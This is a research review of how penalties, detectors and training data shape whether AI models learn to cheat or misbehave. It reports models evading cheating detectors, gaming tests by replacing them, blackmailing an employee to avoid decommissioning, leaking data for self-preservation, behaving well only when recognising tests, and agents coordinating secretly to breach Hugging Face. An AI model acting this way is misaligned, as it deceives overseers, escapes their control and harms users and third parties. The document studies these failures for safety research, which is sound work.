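Developers can also leave flagged answers out of training. The model then receives neither a positive nor a negative reward for cheating that the detector catches. In the programming task, dropping answers flagged by the probe prevented the measured form of evasion. Some runs still ended in cheating, because the probe had missed some cheats from the start. With the judge, dropping answers was no better than penalising them.

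Dropping flagged answers from training failed in four of ten runs even when the detector was perfect. Wong and colleagues trace this to their definition of cheating, which covered only wrong programs that passed because the model had replaced the tests. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem correctly stayed in training and earned full reward, which reinforced the replacement. Penalising the cheating answers would have somewhat discouraged it, because they replaced the tests too. Without that penalty, the model replaced the tests more often until it was cheating again.

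### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues then tried to improve the detectors in two other tasks. They lowered the threshold for flagging, used easier problems, and either switched to a stronger judge or dropped the answers that a probe flagged.

In the medical task, patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. The first probe didn't reduce this kind of flattery. The improved probe and judge reduced it by 22 and 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the flaw, with little or no loss of medical accuracy.

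The improved probe achieved this even though, in tests before training, it had flagged 48% of acceptable answers after its threshold was lowered to raise recall from 18% to 75%. Dropping so many good answers wastes training data, but it did little harm here, and penalising them would have been riskier.

In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, and the model learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced this invention by 86 percentage points, and the improved probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies in earlier tests but only about 30% of those produced during training.

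The improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but produced only part of the improvement in the biographies that a better reward would have. A reference article supported 23% of the biographies' claims before training and 49% after training without the flaw. The share was 11% when the model exploited the flaw with no detector, and 32% with the improved judge.

No method that Wong and colleagues tested removed cheating completely without affecting performance. They studied only one small model, knew which flaws to look for, and could label cheating automatically. Developers of larger models may face many unfamiliar kinds of cheating at once, with no reliable labels for choosing a threshold.

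### Checking with a second detector

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second detector out of training to check whether the model has learned to evade the first. This helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Wong and colleagues tested three judges that were not used in training. These judges' accuracy on the trained model's answers fell by 30% to 34%, not much less than the 43% fall for the judge used in training. Wong and colleagues caution that the judges or their instructions may have been too weak.

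Experts could instead check a random sample of the trained model's answers, without using a detector to choose them. Ten answers would almost certainly expose a model that lies 90% of the time, but any sample small enough for experts to check could still miss very rare lies.

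## What makes the lesson of a penalty carry over to untrained situations?

The lesson of a penalty seems to carry over best when training covers varied situations, when the model also learns reasons for behaving well, and when text from its earlier training has taught it the general idea behind the correction. Experiments with language models give some support to each factor. But most of the evidence comes from AI companies testing their own models, and most of the experiments trained models on examples of good behaviour instead of penalising bad behaviour.

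### Two expectations about what a correction teaches

Suppose developers penalise the coding agent for deleting a failing check. The penalty changes parameters that the agent also uses in other situations, so the effect spreads beyond deleting checks. Researchers disagree about which other situations it will affect.

A model may already know what cheating is from reading about it, so a few corrections may be enough to evoke the whole concept. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models first learn from text to simulate many different characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a penalty for deleting a check changes what kind of character the Assistant is, and a character too honest to delete the check wouldn't falsify an expense report either.

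The best evidence for this view comes from training in which bad behaviour spread to new situations. Models trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful advice and deceiving people in unrelated conversations, as Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). This is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and more efficient. If general misbehaviour is easier to learn than one narrow kind, the same may be true of good behaviour. Some caution is warranted, though, because experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment.

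The opposing expectation is that nothing in training favours the intended lesson over a narrower one that fits equally well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start from this worry in *Model Spec Midtraining*, arguing that examples of good behaviour do not fully specify the principle behind them.

Some alignment researchers argue that competence generalises more reliably than good values do. A coding agent with a mistaken belief about a software library finds out when its program crashes, and it can then correct the belief. An agent that has learned only to leave test files alone gets no such signal when it edits a settings file. Even if it notices that the lesson it learned is narrower than the one intended, it will judge the difference by the values it already has. The rewards may also favour the wrong lesson, because an agent that exploits reviewers' mistakes earns slightly more than an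 honest one.

A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Treat the broad lesson ("don't cheat") and the narrow one ("don't edit files whose names begin with 'test'") as rival explanations of the rewards. Then

odds of broad over narrow after training = odds before training × (fit of the broad lesson ÷ fit of the narrow lesson)

Here "fit" means the probability of the rewarded behaviour under a given lesson. This calculation helps us think about what can be determined from the data, though a neural network doesn't literally perform it.

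Suppose the narrow lesson starts out ten times as likely as the broad one. Ten thousand more penalties for editing test files leave the odds unchanged, because both lessons fit them perfectly. Then the agent trains in ten situations without test files, where the broad lesson predicts the rewarded behaviour every time and the narrow lesson predicts it only half the time. The broad lesson fits these ten situations 2^10, or 1,024, times as well, so it becomes about 100 times as likely as the narrow one. If the detector misses cheating in those situations and the agent earns a reward for it, the odds shift toward the narrow lesson instead.

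The first expectation is about which lessons a model favours before training, and the second is mostly about how well a lesson fits the rewards. Both could be right, since a model might strongly favour broad lessons and still learn a bad one if the rewards reinforce it.

### Ten thousand refusals

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a serious failure in its language model, Claude. Its researchers had placed models in fictional dilemmas where a harmful action would protect the model or its goal. In one, the model learns from company emails that the employee about to decommission it is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. Of the other two tests used here, one lets the model sabotage research and the other lets it frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

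Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes: the safety training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills had a bad side effect, or the safety training had a gap. They think a gap is the most likely cause, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests involved acting through tools.

Part of their evidence is that misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused it. This argument is weaker than it looks because the environments in this run targeted harmlessness, so the run provides little evidence about whether training on coding or mathematics contributed to the problem.

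When safety training doesn't cover a situation, Kutasov and colleagues think the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which an AI threatened with shutdown behaves badly. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in the sabotage test when the scenario gave it another name. Some of what it learned in safety training apparently depended on the name "Claude". Pessimists expect this kind of narrow learning, although the model also misbehaved at a high rate under its own name.

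The researchers first tried to reduce the misalignment by generating scenarios with the same structure as the tests, keeping about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not take the harmful option, and training the model to imitate them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the responses with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in its ordinary training worked even less well. They suspect that the preference model, much like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in this kind of situation.

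The lesson barely carried over to the tests, which is striking because the training scenarios closely resembled them. This is possibly because the model was learning from refusals much like those it already produced about 78% of the time. The method also discarded bad responses without penalising them, so the result doesn't show what 10,000 penalties would have done.

Next, the researchers added an instruction when generating the responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an agent that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, argues openly against rules it finds unjust and leaves the final decision to people. The assistant again refused in every response, but it now tended to discuss its ethical obligations. Before, it had often just done the task and ignored the harmful option. Training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

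| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Refusals in near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Dataset size does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. The reasoning here was the explanation the assistant wrote in its reply. The model's separate private reasoning was switched off in all these datasets.

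### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the most interesting for carry-over. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools, isn't under threat and doesn't have to act. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice did as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies.

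The model trained on advice also scored better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on either set of near-copies. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the near-copies and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the near-copies.

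The variety of the dilemmas did little without good answers. To produce the data, a model drafted a user's question, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while consulting the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Leaving out the revision of the questions raised the misalignment rate to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no training at all.

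The answers mattered far more than the questions. It is harder to say whether the reasons in the answers made the difference, because a rewrite can also correct a wrong conclusion, fix the tone or remove a careless suggestion, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. Their experiments give stronger evidence for the combined effect of better answers and reasons than for the effect of reasons alone.

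A sample response gives some idea of what the model learned. Before training, a model that chose blackmail admitted this was an ethical grey area but went ahead because its main goal was at stake. After training, the model worked through five options, including gossiping to management about the affair, and concluded that the company had the right to replace it. It had been trained only to advise other people on their decisions, not to make this one itself.

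Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written answers. Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, had similar effects, but they give no comparable figures. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. If an agent earns +1 for skipping a test through the settings file, that reward would still reinforce the skipping, despite whatever the agent had learned from giving advice.

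### Teaching the principle before the examples

If the odds before training matter so much, developers could try to change them. Li and colleagues do this by adding a stage called midtraining between a model's pretraining on general text and its fine-tuning on examples. In this stage, they train the model on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, which describes how its developers want it to behave and why.

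In their simplest experiment, they first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about an assistant's preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

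The examples were identical, so they can't explain the difference. This is direct evidence for the pessimists' premise that examples alone don't determine which lesson a model learns. It also supports the optimists' hope, because prior knowledge determined which lesson the model took from them. Models that read the documents but never trained on the cheese conversations generalised less well than models that did both.

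Li and colleagues then tested Qwen models in a scenario where an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The training conversations were short and involved no tools. For comparison, they used a version of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

| Model | Before | Examples with written-out reasoning | Documents, then examples |
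|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned behaviour. Combining documents and examples lowered the rate far more than either did alone. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about a fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. But this advantage can disappear with enough data. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, its misalignment rate approached zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents helped.

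The test situation was less new to these models than it seems from the training conversations. The Model Spec in this experiment dealt specifically with self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models had therefore been trained on extensive discussion of the temptation in the test. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be documents explaining why nobody should delete customers' data. Such documents could be very useful, but people can write them only for dangers they have already thought of.

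Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. They tested three specs that shared five core rules. One contained only these rules, another also explained the values behind each rule, and a third, as long as the second, added many detailed subrules. Both longer specs improved behaviour in the tests. With the core rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12%, and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate was 6% with the core rules alone, 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations. Explanations seem to reduce this misuse more than subrules do, but the result doesn't support the stronger claim that rules generalise badly.

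### When reading about good behaviour doesn't help

Stories can also shift a model's expectations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on fiction in which an AI behaves well, none of it aimed at blackmail or the other tests. Adding about 12,000 such stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Their best mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

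OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behave well, another on 230,000 in which they behave badly, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

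The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did as well as or better than the third. In one test, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. The three did not differ significantly on average on tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training.

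A plausible explanation for the difference from Li and colleagues' result is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so its model never received corrections that the documents could help it interpret. Li and colleagues had also found that documents alone had a weak effect. The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of documents, roughly eight times as many as Li and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues showed that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning in environments that again targeted harmlessness.

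This explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic's stories helped even when followed only by general chat training. The two companies used different stories, models and tests, and nobody has yet combined one company's documents with the other's training.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried both methods on Gemini 3 Flash, midtraining it on documents that described Gemini's intended traits and training it on conversations in which the assistant showed them. They then tested the model in four kinds of situation unlike those conversations, including one where a simulated therapy client pressed it to confirm delusions. Training on conversations improved results in all four, with gains from mild to significant. Midtraining improved results in most of them, but only after many weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities.

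Some early midtrained models could list the traits they were meant to have but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so knowledge and behaviour are somewhat related. But a model that can recite the rule against tampering with tests may still tamper with them.

### A lesson can spread too far

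A lesson can also carry over too broadly. Google DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem when they tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Each training example was sensible, but because nearly all of them ended in a clarifying question, the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

One explanation is that a dataset full of "in situation X, do Y" can teach a model to do Y regardless of the situation. The remedy is to include situations where Y would be wrong, and mixing in ordinary training data helped. Similarly, if every episode that mentions a database ends in a penalty, a coding agent may learn to avoid databases altogether.

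A penalty also doesn't determine what the model will do instead. Google DeepMind's researchers saw this when they tried DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It increases the quantity

log(new ÷ old probability of the better answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse answer)

Suppose both answers start at a probability of 10%. If the better answer falls to 5% and the worse one to 0.01%, this quantity rises from 0 to about 6.2, so the change counts as a large improvement in training. But the model now gives the better answer half as often, and about 95% of the probability is now on answers that nobody compared.

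With Gemini, ordinary DPO similarly made the worse answers extremely unlikely without making the better ones more likely. A modified version that limits this effect worked about as well as imitating good answers, and occasionally slightly better, but it was harder to keep stable. The researchers decided it wasn't worth the trouble. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on penalties, because training the model away from bad examples added so little.

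### Rewards can carry over too

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI provide the clearest evidence from reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations designed to call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and trained a second model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of compute.

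The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three. It became less likely to deceive people when using tools, although the added conversations hadn't specifically trained good behaviour with tools.

In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, and the tests covered other subjects. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. That is a large gain for a model trained to give honest medical advice, but the score is still well below 1.

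These conversations changed the subject but not necessarily the kind of misbehaviour. A model that learns not to invent a medical study has learned something about not inventing results, and cheating on a coding task partly involves inventing results. In the terms used earlier, much of this may be a known danger in a new place. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their tests may share underlying features with the training and regard this as part of their hypothesis.

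To test whether the conversations themselves were responsible, they trained another model on them but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits had improved seven. Varied situations were not enough without a reward for the traits, just as Anthropic's varied dilemmas achieved little without the final rewrite.

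Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

If models had a single concept of misbehaviour, their results on different alignment tests should rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but very low. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Noisy tests would lower these figures, so the true connection may be stronger. Even so, the results suggest that models have several loosely related tendencies to misbehave, and correcting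 one may leave others much as they were.

Bad lessons carry over through reinforcement learning as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models read about ways to exploit rewards, then trained in environments that allowed those exploits. The models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. So if a reviewer misses the coding agent's cheating and rewards the result, the agent may learn other kinds of misbehavior besides skipping tests.

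Instructing a model to misbehave during training can limit this spread. Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way was less likely to misbehave later without those instructions, and they call the technique inoculation prompting. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar technique reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed from learning to cheat. The persona view could explain this, since a model that cheats when told to is acting like an obedient character, rather than a dishonest one who cheats against instructions. If that's right, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on how it interprets the action that earned it.

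Small changes to the training environments can help too. Kutasov and colleagues took chats in which users made harmful requests, wrote more varied background instructions and added descriptions of tools that were irrelevant to the requests. They left the requests unchanged. Models trained with some of these altered chats improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the effect substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its results section, and the second description seems safer. Irrelevant tools take almost no effort to add, though, and they may stop a model from learning that safety rules apply only when it has no tools.

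### Better behaviour or better test recognition?

All of these results depend on tests, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises one. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate *m*. If it recognises a share *t* of tests, the measured rate is

(1 − *t*) × *m*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 22% of the tests it doesn't recognize as tests (*m* = 22%) and in none of those it does. If it recognizes none of them, the measured rate is 22%. If training raised recognition to 95% and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 1.1%, about what Kutasov and colleagues measured after their most successful training. The drop alone therefore can't show that the model would behave better with a real company's emails. As in the absent supervisor problem, the model may behave well only when it thinks researchers are watching.

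Kutasov and colleagues partly guarded against this by experimenting on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models couldn't have encountered it in pretraining, but they could still have detected that it was artificial. Training on near-copies of the test makes the problem worse, because the copies share whatever features reveal that it is a test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. This objection applies less to the advice data, which look nothing like the tests.

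Artificial tests can also exaggerate misbehaviour. If Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, it might have been less likely to blackmail anyone in an ordinary, realistic office. Some of the improvement could then come from the model no longer playing the villain in stories, which is welcome but not quite what the developers wanted to measure.

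Jagadeesh and colleagues have the best evidence that test recognition is not the whole explanation. Sixteen of their 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT conversations, where prompts have fewer signs of being a test. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 percentage points. If the overall average of 9.1 gives every test equal weight, the gain on the other 37 tests was about 11.5 points, roughly three times as large. Test recognition could account for some of that gap, but so could differences in difficulty or in how much misbehaviour there was to remove. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

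Test recognition is especially a problem for scheming tests, because they are meant to detect a model that acts differently when it thinks nobody will notice. A set of tests by Schoen and colleagues (2025) measures covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly at a task. A model could score low because it has given up covert actions or because it has recognized the test. OpenAI, which used some of these tests in its midtraining experiments, says it didn't control for test recognition. Google DeepMind's researchers checked that their simulated conversations seemed realistic before starting them, which should reduce the problem but not remove it.

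More tests based on real use would help, but they mostly contain what people already ask models to do, so they will seldom include a chance to blackmail an employee or wipe a live database. For the rarest and worst failures, developers still depend on invented scenarios, which a capable model may recognize as tests.

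## How reliable must the carry-over be, and what do developers do about the gap?

The required reliability depends on how much harm a single failure can do. If people can notice and undo each failure, quite poor carry-over is tolerable, because developers can penalise new failures as they occur and retrain the agent. If one failure does permanent harm, the agent has to avoid it the first time. AI developers don't yet trust training to ensure this, so they also confine and monitor their models.

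### Learning from failures in use

In his essay *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers then don't have to foresee unusual situations. When circumstances change, the agent may do badly for a while, but its mistakes in that time matter little, and it adapts as developers train it on what actually happens.

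To make this precise, let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the agent makes before training can take account of any given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the agent's total loss, compared with an agent that always behaves as intended, to about ρ × *k* × √*T*. The average loss per decision is then

ρ × *k* ÷ √*T*

For example, a coding agent's bad decision might take at most an hour to repair, and retraining might lag by 1,000 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on the loss after a million decisions is an hour per decision, which is no better than if every decision were bad. The limit falls to six minutes after 100 million decisions and 36 seconds after 10 billion. Halving the lag halves the limit at every stage.

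The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies agents that keep learning while they act. The proof works for convex problems, in which a learner that keeps making small improvements can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano still expects something similar to hold, because an obstacle that slows training should also hold back the well-behaved agent used for comparison. He says he would change his mind if experiments contradicted this.

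The argument depends on AI systems being unable to corrupt their own training or seize resources before developers can retrain them. It also depends on the training procedure scoring each decision correctly. Under these conditions, continual retraining can deal with both known dangers in new places and new kinds of danger, because both lead to penalties once they occur. It doesn't deal with undetected misbehaviour. A coding agent that earns +1 for skipping a test through the settings file will keep earning that reward however often developers retrain the agent.

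Christiano chose the low-stakes case partly to isolate this second problem. He warns that even if every big change took thousands of small steps, the situation could deteriorate in steps that people don't understand. It seems premature to declare the low-stakes problem solved, since some of Cundy and Gleave's models learned to tell the lies that their detector missed, though a later commenter on Christiano's essay argues that current techniques are good enough to do so.

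### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Suppose a coding agent carries out 2 million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 gives it an opportunity to delete records from a live database. What it learned in training carries over in 99% of those cases. Its failure rate per task is

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

The expected number of failures is two a day, or 730 a year. If every customer has a backup that takes an hour to restore, repairs would take 730 hours a year, over which the agent performs 730 million tasks. Each reported deletion also gives developers an example to penalise.

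Now suppose the records are irreplaceable, and the designers want a 99% chance of no deletions in a year. The expected number of failures must then be at most about 0.01 a year. With 73,000 opportunities a year, the agent can fail in no more than about one in 7.3 million. By the rule of three, developers would need about 22 million realistic tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent meets this standard.

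This calculation treats failures as independent, but copies of one model share the same parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The agent might cause no deletions for eleven months, then hundreds in the week after a popular database program changes its default settings. A quiet period is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is safe, and developers have less time to retrain between the first failure and the hundredth.

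### When the first failure can't be undone

In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls the high-stakes problem "generalization without room for mistakes". His concern is an AI system that could escape human control if it chose to. Developers can train and test it only in situations where misbehaviour would be survivable, but they need it to behave well where misbehaviour would be catastrophic. They can't test it in a catastrophic situation without taking the risk they want to avoid. If the system escapes control, they can't correct the mistake and try again.

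Carlsmith doesn't think this is necessarily hard in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon without first rehearsing the landing itself. An AI system also doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable dangerous situation, only in those it will meet.

People can sometimes justify trust without a direct test, but in both of these cases they have advantages that AI developers may lack. People have a long record of how their friends behave, and the moon engineers could test many components separately. A spacecraft also doesn't behave differently because it is being tested.

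Carlsmith lists five difficulties that make the AI case worse. Developers may be unable to judge whether behaviour is good, even in safe tests. They may recognise good behaviour but fail to produce it. They can't create some situations, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer. The system may deliberately work against their safety efforts. Developers also don't understand well how the system works internally. Safe tests become scarcer as systems become more capable, because a system that is very good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more places.

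The first difficulty, the most relevant to failure penalties, is that developers who reward lies or cheating they can't detect may give the system motives that lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Carlsmith adds that nobody knows which flaws in training lead to which failures. For example, a system that learned to cheat on its tasks might cheat again without trying to take over the world.

Carlsmith proposes getting the system to follow instructions reliably in safe situations and preventing it from faking good behaviour there. Developers could then study how its behaviour changes between different safe situations to predict how it will behave in dangerous ones. They would also need instructions that clearly rule out catastrophic actions, which he expects to be easier. Developers can cheaply run enormous numbers of controlled tests on AI systems, which is an advantage over studying people.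 But the predictions depend on ruling out faking, and he thinks the available methods for that could easily fail.

### Finding failures through users' reactions

Developers can learn from failures in use only if they find them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI uses to look for failures that nobody thought to test for. It relies on users reacting when a model fails them, even if they don't realise that it has.

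Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this, and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. When they find such signs, they check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the conversation as evidence. They then group the cases to find common themes. OpenAI uses mood only to guide the search and doesn't train models to improve it. A model trained to improve users' mood could earn reward by flattering them.

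Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, gave delivery times and reported progress, then admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, without a backup or a warning, and the user found out by running it and losing the data.

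The second case shows how much the method's usefulness depends on the stakes. OpenAI can use the complaint to make the next model ask before deleting anything, but this doesn't restore the user's data.

The method can also miss many violations even when the conversations it examines are twice as likely as the rest to contain one. If moods got worse in 10% of conversations, and the method examined only those, it would miss about 82% of all violations.

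Many of the missed conversations would probably involve harms that the user has no reason to notice or mind. A developer will be pleased when all the tests pass, even if the agent skipped one to get that result. Somebody who gets confident but wrong medical advice may be grateful for it. The method can miss harm to other people for the same reason. One of Sheahan's examples is a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge examined the conversation only because the user's pleas for money looked like distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The method is also poorly suited to agents that work for hours without a person in the conversation.

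More capable judges found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. But human experts labelled the problems, so the test can't measure how often the judges miss the kinds of failure that experts would miss too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research worked on the investigation.

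Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the activity against Hugging Face. The agents were originally trying to get around the test's automated scoring, not to attack the company, and many of them believed that their assigned tasks were impossible. Some were, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), and the attack became part of the agents' research into exploiting the scoring system.

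OpenAI found that agents had already begun leaving notes for one another during training runs in May, but this doesn't show what reward or penalty, if any, produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR wants outside experts to examine training data, run the models involved and determine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning. METR had already documented 44 other incidents, at four companies, in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions.

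The August investigation was too limited to settle the matter. OpenAI set its terms, restricted it to one week of events and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices, The Indian Express reports in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. There was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found this analysis "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The investigators noticed no lies in it but weren't confident they would have detected any. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that that report left the most important questions mostly unanswered.

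The incident does show how badly the conditions for low stakes can fail. For two months, nobody realised what the agents were doing, so nobody could correct it. In Christiano's formula, that delay makes *k* very large. The agents also obtained credentials that exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet, and retraining can't reverse that exposure.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delay. It replayed the agents' activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is a fairly easy test, because the designers know what happened and recorded agents can't adapt to the new monitor. Better evidence comes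 from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet without permission. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged several incidents of AI misbehaviour only after other people had reported them. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour even where no harm resulted. One of the first six describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that OpenAI described these as individual cases that don't indicate how common such behaviour is.

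### Rules for rewards and graders

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI, and treats doing so as a goal.

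Under several of the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacking, use AI agents and people to check training data for flaws, and adjust graders to penalise exploits, as The Indian Express explains in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If developers repair the flaw that lets the coding agent skip a test through the settings file, the detector's recall for that trick no longer matters. If they only penalise the trick, the agent can still use it, and the detector has to keep catching it throughout training. Repair therefore seems preferable where possible, but somebody has to find the flaw first.

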